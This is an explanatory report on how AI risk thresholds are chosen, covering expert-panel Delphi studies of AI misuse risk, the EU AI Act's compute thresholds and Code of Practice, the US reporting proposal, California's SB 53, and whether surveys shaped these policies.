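Delphi studies can stop when the experts agree, when their answers no longer change much, or after a fixed number of rounds. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025), a study of software development, used agreement as its stopping rule. The middle half of the answers had to span no more than one point on the rating scale, and the standard deviation could be no more than 1.5. Organisers need to set the rule beforehand so that they can't stop as soon as they like the result.

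The OECD survey by Schuett and colleagues had only one round, so respondents couldn't revise their answers after reading each other's reasons.

### An invented example with seven experts

Suppose a regulator wants to limit the chance that one company's AI model helps someone carry out an attack that kills between 1,000 and 10,000 people. Seven experts each state the highest yearly probability they would accept. The organisers allow two rounds and will report agreement if the middle five answers are within a factor of ten of each other.

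| Expert | First answer | Second answer | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Had read the limit as covering ten companies over ten years |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Accepted C's argument that the risks from different companies add up |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | No change |
| D | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | No change |
| E | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | No change |
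| F | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | None given |
| G | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | Had been thinking of a pandemic that kills millions |

The median is 1 in 100,000 in both rounds. The highest answer is a million times the lowest in the first round, but only 100 times the lowest in the second. The spread of the five middle answers falls from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10, so the panel meets the rule. The median is more useful than the mean because one permissive answer can dominate the mean. The first-round mean is about 1 in 630, a looser limit than six of the seven experts wanted.

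Some of this convergence is an improvement. A and G had misread the question, and B heard a good argument. F may have been persuaded too, or may just have moved towards the group.

The agreement is also weaker than it looks. Three experts want a limit of 1 in 10,000 and three want 1 in 100,000. If D joined the first group, the median would become ten times looser and the panel would still meet its rule. Even a unanimous panel wouldn't prove its limit right, because seven other people might agree on a different number and no measurement can establish how much risk people ought to accept.

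### Two groups, two answers

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used expert panels to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. Its researchers follow the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a modified Delphi. Experts make first estimates, discuss them to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and then make final estimates. They don't have to agree, because the researchers combine the final estimates mathematically.

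In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a two-hour online pilot. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating malware without AI. The experts then estimated the group's chance with an AI model, given the hardest task the model could solve from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They considered five tasks of increasing difficulty, with 15 minutes for each.

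The researchers invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood what was asked. On average, the remaining experts thought that the models available at the time would raise the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

The experts worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. Group A thought that a model able to solve hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that real malware development was messier than the exercises, so success on them meant little.

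The published estimates for the fourth task, which took the fastest human team 244 minutes to solve, show that agreement within a group can be misleading. Group A's estimates initially ranged from 40% to 60%, and finally from 55% to 60%. Both of Group B's final estimates were 33%. The estimates converged within each group, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. The size of the gap is unreliable because these figures come from the five experts whose answers the researchers kept. But if the researchers had convened only one group, they could not have known that another might settle on a very different answer.

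This disagreement matters for capability thresholds because a regulator could be clear about how much risk to accept and still not know which models to restrict. Suppose the regulator decides that AI may raise the criminals' chance of success from 25% to at most 35%. Under Group A's final estimates, a model that could solve the second task, which took the fastest human team 42 minutes, would exceed that limit. Under Group B's, even a model that could solve the 244-minute task would stay below it.

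### Estimating a whole ransomware attack

Later in 2025, SaferAI's researchers tried the method on a complete attack (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. The experts made two rounds of estimates about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, with an online workshop in between. They estimated how AI models of different abilities would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success at each stage and the damage done. For each number, they gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

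Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. Part of the difference may be because probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart experts' estimates can be.

Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average often did not give wider ranges to reflect their greater uncertainty. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range averaged 0.38, and was as low as 0.08 for one expert. Another expert seems to have overlooked the baseline, giving an estimate only a third as large.

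Murray and colleagues hope that such estimates will eventually help policymakers set risk thresholds, but they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which explains SaferAI's approach, notes that the nuclear industry also relies on expert estimates. Nuclear regulators, however, have established limits to compare those estimates with.

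### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study that ran from September to November 2025. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Between rounds, participants saw anonymous comments and charts of the group's answers.

The study covered 24 types of risk, and experts estimated severity only for the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level was "catastrophic", which included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

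The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no additional measures against AI risks. They gave the highest estimates to dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and to weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). Both estimates fell to 12% in a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations. Three other risks stayed above 10% in that scenario: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

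Experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are, which the averages don't show. They also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. For these ratings, consensus meant that at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable".

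Saeri and colleagues write that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. They didn't ask the panel what level was acceptable, so this was their own conclusion. They used 10% as a reference point for comparing risks and say that it isn't an objective threshold.

Their definition of catastrophe would also be too broad for a risk threshold. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. If AI increased that by a fifth for one year, the added cost would be $100 billion. That would be very serious, but few people would accept the same probability of a million deaths. A panel choosing a threshold would need separate questions about the two.

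### Which rules should govern AGI?

The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, asked a broader group about rules for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports on a "Real-Time Delphi" that ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. It had no separate rounds. Participants could return to the website, read new comments and change their answers until the deadline. People from 65 countries took part: 338 signed in, and 229 answered at least one question. (The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), a later summary, gives the number of participants as 335, so it seems to count people who only looked.)

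The most popular design feature was a way for people and automatic systems to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules. Seventy percent of participants rated it 9 or 10 out of 10. Only 29% gave those ratings to built-in software that would let authorities audit the AGI continuously.

Participants were more divided over who should be in charge. They rated five models of global governance, and between 41% and 51% considered each one effective or very effective. Some doubted that a United Nations agency could enforce rules on AGI when the UN had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Others preferred a decentralised system with less regulation.

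One recommendation was that governments "establish criteria for when AGI can act autonomously". Such criteria would be a threshold, but governments would have to decide where to set it.

*Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* describes another Delphi study, in which researchers used interviews, two online surveys and two virtual workshops to explore how governments could respond to biological weapons made with new technology.

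| Study | Panel | Format | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, malware pilot | 7 experts who answered every question | Two estimates per task, with discussion | How likely is harm? |
| Murray and colleagues, ransomware study | 9 experts | Two rounds and a workshop | How likely and how large is harm? |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts | Three rounds | How likely is harm, and which risks matter most? |
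| The Millennium Project | 229 people who answered | Continuous, for six and a half weeks | Which rules matter most? |

### Using a panel to set a capability threshold

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, includes sample text in which a panel sets thresholds. In this example, eight biosecurity experts agree after three rounds that a test score of 45–65% is moderately concerning and that anything higher is highly concerning. Developers might respond to a moderate score with more monitoring and to a high one with stronger mitigations.

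A real panel could set capability thresholds this way, but the organisers should ask separately how much a model with a given score would help an attacker and how much help is too much.

In their 2026 proposal for common thresholds across companies, Anterola and colleagues separate the estimate of harm from the choice of a limit to compare it with. For cyberattacks, they calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. They chose most of these inputs themselves as illustrations, and want a mature version to use IDEA panels and better data.

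### Should regulators use Delphi to choose a risk threshold?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the companies it graded had stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it was unclear what probability of such harm the company would accept. Researchers could ask a Delphi panel what probability would be acceptable.

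The best reason to use Delphi is that the experts have to explain their answers. Numerical limits are easy to misunderstand, as the invented example of A and G shows. Participants in SaferAI's pilot also needed to know how well the victims were defended and how much time the criminals had. Anonymous answers give junior experts more influence, because the others can't defer to a famous name. SaferAI gave up some of that protection by holding discussions, which allowed faster clarification.

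Anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to conform, since experts can still see what the majority answered. Organisers could make conformity easier to detect by asking experts to explain every change to their answers and by running two panels that don't see each other's answers. If the panels settled on very different limits, as SaferAI's groups did with their estimates, the difference would show that agreement within one panel doesn't mean experts generally agree.

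Panel selection is harder to fix. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) had planned focus groups around Washington, but was warned that experts there were likely to favour particular positions. AI risk studies have a similar problem. Some experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues nominated themselves and may have been unusually worried about AI. Many panellists became co-authors of the paper, whose authors include Deepika Raman and Jessica Newman from the Berkeley report and Nicholas Caputo from the Oxford memo on risk tiers.

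Even a representative panel might never agree on how much risk to accept. Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about who is exposed to a risk is largely factual, so better evidence could reduce it, but they think disagreement about who is responsible is largely about values. Acceptable risk also depends on values, so another round of technical evidence may not bring people closer to agreement.

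Delphi studies are slow, too. Lorenz and Fritz cite a typical duration of three to four months for three rounds. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a process that ran from February to November 2024, including time spent preparing the statements that experts rated. AI can change a lot in that time. According to Murray and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of the Cybench tasks. By October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve more than half.

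Lorenz and Fritz propose replacing the human panel with several copies of an AI model, each playing a different expert. In their tests, these panels predicted how well AI systems would do on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with average errors of about 4 to 6 percentage points for the two leading models they tested. Predictions about real attacks are harder to check. In SaferAI's ransomware study, simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human panel, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's. AI panels might help researchers update estimates between human studies, but using them to choose the acceptable level of risk would mean that AI companies' products helped set the limits on those companies.

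Slowness matters much more for estimates of what AI can do than for a limit on acceptable risk. A new model may help criminals far more than the last one did, but that doesn't make an additional thousand deaths more acceptable. A regulator could therefore ask a panel that includes members of the public to choose the risk limit every few years, and ask technical experts to update the corresponding capability thresholds more often. It should publish every panellist's final answer as well as the median, so people can see whether the panel agreed on 1 in 100,000 or was split between that and 1 in 10,000.

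## What changed when regulators consulted on draft thresholds?

In July 2025, after a public consultation, the European Commission raised one of its draft compute thresholds tenfold. The threshold for the strictest duties stayed at 10²⁵ operations. A US proposal to collect reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations never became a final rule, but California wrote the same number into law. These thresholds determine who the rules cover, not how much risk is acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice addresses acceptable risk, but its final version leaves companies to define their own limits.

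### Two different jobs for a threshold

A **threshold of scope** determines which models or companies a rule applies to. A **threshold of acceptable risk** marks the point at which a company must reduce the danger or stop. For example, a government might require yearly inspections for lorries above a certain weight and ban any lorry whose brakes fail a test. A lorry above that weight isn't necessarily dangerous, and its weight alone doesn't take it off the road.

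Regulators can accept a rough scope threshold because they can add another way to catch the dangerous models it misses. But a badly placed threshold for acceptable risk keeps a useful model off the market or exposes people to harm. This is probably one reason regulators have been more willing to set numbers for scope than for acceptable risk.

Training compute suits this purpose because a company can calculate it in advance. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, gave a formula in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). The formula multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, running at 40% of that speed, would reach 10²³ operations in about seven hours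 and 10²⁵ in about 29 days.

### The EU's two levels

Under the AI Act, most providers of general-purpose AI models must document their models, and all must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

The Act itself sets the threshold for the stricter duties at 10²⁵ training operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training starts.

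The company can argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require the company to provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The company can't justify an exception by pointing to its safeguards because, in the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep assessing and reducing.

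The threshold of 10²⁵ operations therefore determines which models the rules cover. A company whose model passes it must follow the rules regardless of its safeguards, but doesn't have to stop merely because the model passed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

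The Act sets no numerical threshold for the basic duties. It defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to a recital in the law's explanatory introduction, this should include models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on "a large amount of data", but the Commission had to decide how much data that meant.

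### From 10²² to 10²³ operations

The consultation ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The AI Office proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training took more than 10²² operations. It chose this threshold because developers typically used about that much compute to train models with a billion parameters.

The final guidelines, published on 18 July, raised the threshold to 10²³ operations. The European Commission explains in a footnote that the examples behind the draft had included several models trained with fewer operations than this, but that universities, research non-profits and similar groups had trained them purely for research. The Commission decided that these models did not represent those the Act should cover.

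The AI Office estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training examples. For text, each example is a token, which is a word or part of a word. With a billion parameters, 10²² operations allow for about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10²³ for about 17 trillion. The Commission had therefore raised what it counted as "a large amount of data" by a factor of ten. It did not derive either compute figure from an estimate of harm.

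The explanation is reasonable as a way to keep small research projects out of the rules. It fits less well with the Act's definition, which depends on what a model can do, because a model with a billion parameters is no less versatile when a university trains it.

It is also unclear whether respondents asked for the change. The Commission took account of the consultation, comments from member states and advice from a pool of experts at its Joint Research Centre, but the footnote doesn't attribute the new number to any of them. The respondents included groups other than AI developers, such as AFME, a trade association for financial firms, which replied with *Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope of the General-purpose AI Rules*. The Commission could have made its reasoning easier to follow by publishing how many respondents wanted a higher compute threshold, a lower one or none, and their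 reasons.

| | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute level for a general-purpose model | More than 10²² operations | More than 10²³ operations |
| What the model must be able to generate | Text or images | Text or speech, or images or video from text |
| Effect of passing the level | A presumption that evidence can overturn | An "indicative criterion" with exceptions |
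| Further training by the same company | A distinct model if it uses more than a third of the relevant threshold | Part of the same model |
| Modification by another company | New duties if it uses more than a third of a fixed threshold | New duties if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute |
| Presumption of systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |

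### Smaller changes in the guidelines

The Commission said it added speech because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, whether they produce it as text or as sound. It also kept exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, whereas an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10²³ might be.

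One example in the final text doesn't match the new criterion, which covers models that make images from text. The European Commission treats a model that only sharpens images as meeting the criterion, then excludes it because its abilities are narrow. An image sharpener doesn't make images from text, so it fails the criterion and would be excluded anyway. The example was probably left over from the draft, where any model that generated images could qualify.

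The Commission also stopped treating some of a company's own later versions as distinct models because, it said, developers build models through many overlapping steps, so it is hard to tell where one ends and the next begins. Everything the company does after starting the main training run now counts as part of the same model, and the company must assess the model's risks throughout.

The change for outside companies probably had little immediate effect, because the AI Office had assumed that few or no modifications reached even the draft's limit. It could matter more as companies use more compute to adapt models. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations to modify a systemic-risk model that took 6 × 10²⁵ to train. Under the draft, the company would have taken on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model, because it exceeded the fixed limit of about 3 × 10²⁴. Under the final guidelines,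 it would take on those duties only if it used more than 2 × 10²⁵.

### Why has 10²⁵ stayed the same?

The guidelines could not change the systemic-risk threshold because the Act sets it. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without waiting for wider reform of the law.

Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who had also answered the OECD's consultation, was among the experts who supported a revision.

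The number of models above the threshold was part of the problem. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law, the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumes that about 5 to 15 providers will have systemic-risk duties. The website also cites estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one provider can have many models.

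The Commission's review of the compute threshold was still on the agenda in February 2026. In an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission listed the review among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months.

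The EU then amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, stayed on schedule. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing the 10²⁵ figure by early December 2026.

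A revision would have to account for the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects that level to change over time, but the threshold is a fixed number of operations. If the Commission raises the number to keep up, a model that counted as a systemic risk in 2025 may no longer count as one in 2027, without having become any less dangerous.

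That could still be sensible. Defenders may have adapted to the older model by then, and the AI Office can closely supervise only a limited number of companies. But a threshold of acceptable risk shouldn't move just because a competitor has released a more capable model.

### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

Companies can choose to sign and follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Independent experts chaired the groups that wrote it. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025.

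The first draft asked providers of models with systemic risk to define tiers of severity, including one at which a risk would be intolerable without safeguards. This closely resembled what companies had promised in Seoul. Later drafts developed the idea into acceptance criteria, which a provider would use to decide whether the remaining risk was low enough to continue.

The final Code requires a provider to define measurable capability tiers for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The provider must include at least one tier that its model hasn't reached and may add other measures, such as risk estimates. For other systemic risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must justify its choices, allow a margin of safety and continue only if it finds the risk acceptable.

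No version of the Code set a common limit. One company could stop when a model doubles a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, and another could wait until novices perform as well as experts. The AI Office could challenge either company's reasoning, but the Code would give it no number to compare their limits with. This is stronger than the Seoul commitments because a regulator can now ask a company to defend its limit, but the company still proposes how much danger other people should accept.

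The list of risks did change. Large-scale discrimination was among the systemic risks in the first draft, but it isn't one of the four for which the final Code requires tiers. The Berkeley researchers argued for keeping discrimination on such a list, while the Frontier Model Forum favoured a focus on the most severe, large-scale risks. The final Code is closer to the Forum's position, but that doesn't show that its arguments caused the change.

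### Who influenced the Code?

The AI Office reported that more than 1,000 stakeholders from industry, civil society, academia and elsewhere had contributed. Participants could send comments and attend meetings but did not vote on the text, so the number of participants doesn't show how much influence any group had.

In April 2025, the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had privileged access. The developers attended separate workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while many other participants had fewer opportunities to make their case. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process because it thought the draft did too little to protect access to reliable information.

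Regulators had a practical reason to consult model providers separately: the providers would have to carry out the measures and knew which ones their staff could perform. But providers also had the most to gain from lenient rules, and meetings on technical feasibility can easily turn into discussions of how much risk is acceptable.

Some companies were also unhappy. Meta refused to sign the final Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Either side could have won most of what it wanted and still complained, so complaints from both don't prove that the text was balanced.

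The experts explained their general approach when they published the drafts, but did not link each change in the tiers to particular comments. A reader can see from the versions that discrimination, for example, is no longer in its original tier, but cannot tell whether companies, governments or the experts themselves were responsible for the change.

### The US reporting proposal

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report every quarter on their most compute-intensive AI work. The rule would have covered any company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months, as well as the owners of very large computing clusters.

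The threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Like the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, it set the scope of the rules. Companies would have reported on their training plans, their security against theft and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The proposal did not say which results would be unacceptable, and passing the threshold would not have required a company to pause.

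The bureau accepted comments until 11 October and specifically asked about the thresholds, the quarterly schedule and how to collect and store the information. One dispute was about the bureau's legal authority. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies for national defence, and critics of the executive order had argued that Congress never meant the law to support continuing oversight of AI.

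On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order, and no final rule appears to have followed. US agencies normally respond to comments, or at least the important ones, when they publish a final rule, so there is no official account of which comments the bureau would have accepted. The proposal ended because a new president rejected the policy behind it, not because the consultation had exposed a flaw in the threshold, so its end is weak evidence of whether 10²⁶ was a good number.

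### California's experts and SB 53

California reached the same number by a different route. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have been banned from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. The bill therefore set a numerical threshold for which models it covered but defined acceptable risk in words.

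Newsom objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts led by Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li for advice. The group published a draft in March 2025, accepted comments until 8 April and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June.

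The report compares four bases for a scope threshold: the developer's characteristics, such as its size; the cost of building a model, including compute; the model's capabilities; and its impact after release, such as the number of users. The experts thought general thresholds based on the developer were undesirable. They found compute the most attractive measure of cost, but thought it would usually work best combined with other measures. They also wanted policymakers to match thresholds to the purpose of each rule and update them as the technology changed.

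Anthropic welcomed the draft's emphasis on transparency. The clearest change in the final version was that the experts reported more evidence since March that models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Their advice on thresholds stayed broadly the same, and they did not recommend an acceptable probability of harm.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer of such a model has some duties, including reporting critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

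The law combines compute with a second measure, as the experts advised, but that measure is the developer's size, the basis they liked least. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and $50 million in revenue could build the most capable model in the world without having to publish a framework. The revenue limit does protect small companies from extra costs, and the law doesn't flatly contradict the experts, who objected to general developer thresholds. But revenue is a better guide to whether a company can afford to comply than to whether its model is dangerous.

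SB 53 drops the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk and instead requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. For a risk to count as catastrophic, the model would have to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no minimum probability for the incident. The template that Koessler and colleagues propose for a risk threshold includes both a level of harm and a probability.

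SB 53 kept the vetoed bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped its standard for blocking a release. The experts' report helps explain this change, because its advice centred on transparency and outside scrutiny. It doesn't fully explain why a governor who had criticised a focus on large models later signed a law with the same compute threshold. One difference is that a mistake now has less serious consequences, since passing the threshold under SB 53 leads to disclosure and reporting rather than a possible ban on release.

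From 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the state's definitions still fit the technology and advise the legislature on changes. The legislature would have to pass a new law to change the threshold, whereas the European Commission can amend its own by delegated act.

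## Did the surveys and workshops shape policy?

There is little evidence that the surveys and workshops shaped policy. Anthropic and OpenAI published capability thresholds before the OECD sought views on them, and governments have not adopted the common thresholds they discussed in Seoul. Some of the people who drafted the EU's Code of Practice knew this research, but the final Code lacks the research's most distinctive proposals. Companies have since moved closer to expert opinion on outside checks and further from it on pausing, but other events explain both changes better than the surveys do.

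### How to tell influence from coincidence

A policy can match a survey because officials read the survey. It can also match because officials and experts had read the same earlier paper, or because the experts were describing what companies already did. Four tests help to tell these apart:

1. The exercise came before the policy.
2. The policy, or the people who wrote it, cite the exercise.
3. The policy contains something distinctive to the exercise, such as an unusual number.
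4. No earlier source explains the match.

If a regulator limited uplift to 25 percentage points and cited the Berkeley report, that would pass the first three tests. But Anthropic used the same number before the report did, so the regulator might have chosen it even without the report.

A survey can't have influenced a policy that came before it, unless the policy's drafters saw early results. A missing citation is much weaker evidence that a survey had no influence, because laws rarely cite surveys and officials may pick up an idea in a meeting without recording its source.

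### What came first

| Date | Surveys, reports and workshops | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2023 | Survey on AGI safety practices | |
| September–December 2023 | | Anthropic, then OpenAI, publish capability thresholds |
| May 2024 | | Seoul commitments and ministerial statement |
| July–October 2024 | OECD consultation and survey; survey on mitigations | |
| November 2024 | Early OECD results; results on mitigations; Berkeley working paper | First draft of the EU Code |
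| December 2024 | Berkeley workshop | Second draft of the EU Code |
| February 2025 | Berkeley report; OECD session in Paris | Paris summit |
| July 2025 | | Final EU Code |
| August 2025 | Full OECD paper | |
| September 2025 | | California's SB 53 |
| February 2026 | | New Delhi summit; Anthropic drops its pledge to pause |
| September 2026 | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit outside evaluators |

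The OECD survey came roughly a year too late to explain why companies adopted capability thresholds. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, already included a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. OpenAI's first framework followed in December and allowed deployment only of models whose risk was "medium" or lower after mitigations. Schuett and colleagues report that respondents supported a pause when a company has no adequate mitigations, and they acknowledge that existing frameworks "already contain commitments along these lines".

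The 2023 survey on safety practices came before the companies' policies, but about half its respondents worked at AGI laboratories, so it may have recorded ideas that the companies were already preparing to adopt. Its questions also referred to "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities without defining them, so Anthropic and OpenAI had to work out for themselves which capabilities counted.

Companies also influenced at least one of the surveys. Uuk and colleagues chose which mitigations to ask about partly by whether some companies had already implemented them, and their sources included documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023. A company that later adopts one of these measures may therefore be copying a competitor rather than responding to the survey.

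### Did the EU Code draw on the OECD survey?

The OECD survey team presented its early results on 14 November 2024, the day the first draft of the Code came out, so the presentation could have influenced only the three later versions. The full paper came out a month after the final Code, which it cites as an example of a regulation where thresholds are central.

Some of the drafters knew about the survey much earlier. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, had answered the OECD survey. Schuett's team also thanks both men, and another of the nine, Daniel Privitera, for feedback, suggestions or support. Bengio spoke at the meeting where the team presented its early results.

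This shows that the survey's findings could have reached the drafters, but not that the drafters used them. Anderljung had co-written a paper on risk thresholds before the survey began, so his views may have influenced the survey and the Code separately.

The drafters did cite the OECD, but for a different project. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) explain that they selected systemic risks by considering, among other things, whether major international documents recognised them. They gave four examples of such documents, including an OECD report on potential future risks and benefits of AI. The expert group behind that report also discussed the threshold survey. This is the clearest sign of OECD influence on the Code, but it concerns which risks to cover, not where to set thresholds. The drafters might also have reached the same list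 using only the other three documents.

The second draft's measures on risk tiers don't cite any surveys. The final text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names a RAND report on protecting model weights, so the drafters were willing to name outside research. But the text's commitments on safety frameworks, risk analysis and risk acceptance don't mention the OECD survey, the survey on mitigations or the Berkeley report.

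The Code's content doesn't suggest that the OECD survey influenced it either. Respondents favoured having a panel of stakeholders set thresholds, but the Code leaves that to each company. A company must describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed, but it could comply by explaining that they have no influence beyond independent evaluations.

### The survey on mitigations and the Berkeley report

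Uuk and colleagues wanted their results to inform the Code, and they appear to have succeeded. At least six of their eight priority measures have counterparts in its second draft, including outside assessment, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a tier of unacceptable risk.

The AI Act explains much of this match. It already required evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting, so the drafters had to cover them whatever the experts said.

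Whistleblower protection is a better test because it wasn't among those duties. Between 66% and 75% of the surveyed experts thought it would reduce risk, depending on the area. It had its own commitment in the second draft, but it was weakened after the survey came out, and in the final Code it appears mainly among examples of a healthy risk culture. The drafters seem to have wanted more, since the chairs wrote in a statement accompanying the final text that gaps in legal protection for whistleblowers remain.

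The survey's intolerable risk thresholds were limits chosen by a third party, and crossing one would trigger an immediate halt. The final Code has neither third-party limits nor an immediate halt, since a company sets its own criteria and can add mitigations until it finds the risk acceptable.

Rishi Bommasani, one of the survey's co-authors, was also a vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency and copyright. He isn't among the nine people named as leading the safety chapter. According to a footnote in the paper, the study began before his involvement in the Code and is "entirely unrelated" to it. The study could be independent of the Code and still aim to inform it, as the team hoped. The findings could also have reached the drafters through Bommasani, but there is no evidence that they did.

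The Berkeley report appeared in February 2025, early enough that it could have influenced the last two versions of the Code. However, the only documented influence is the Code's effect on the report. The Berkeley team credits the Code's second draft with helping to change its approach. The final Code has no 25-point limit and doesn't require tiers for discrimination.

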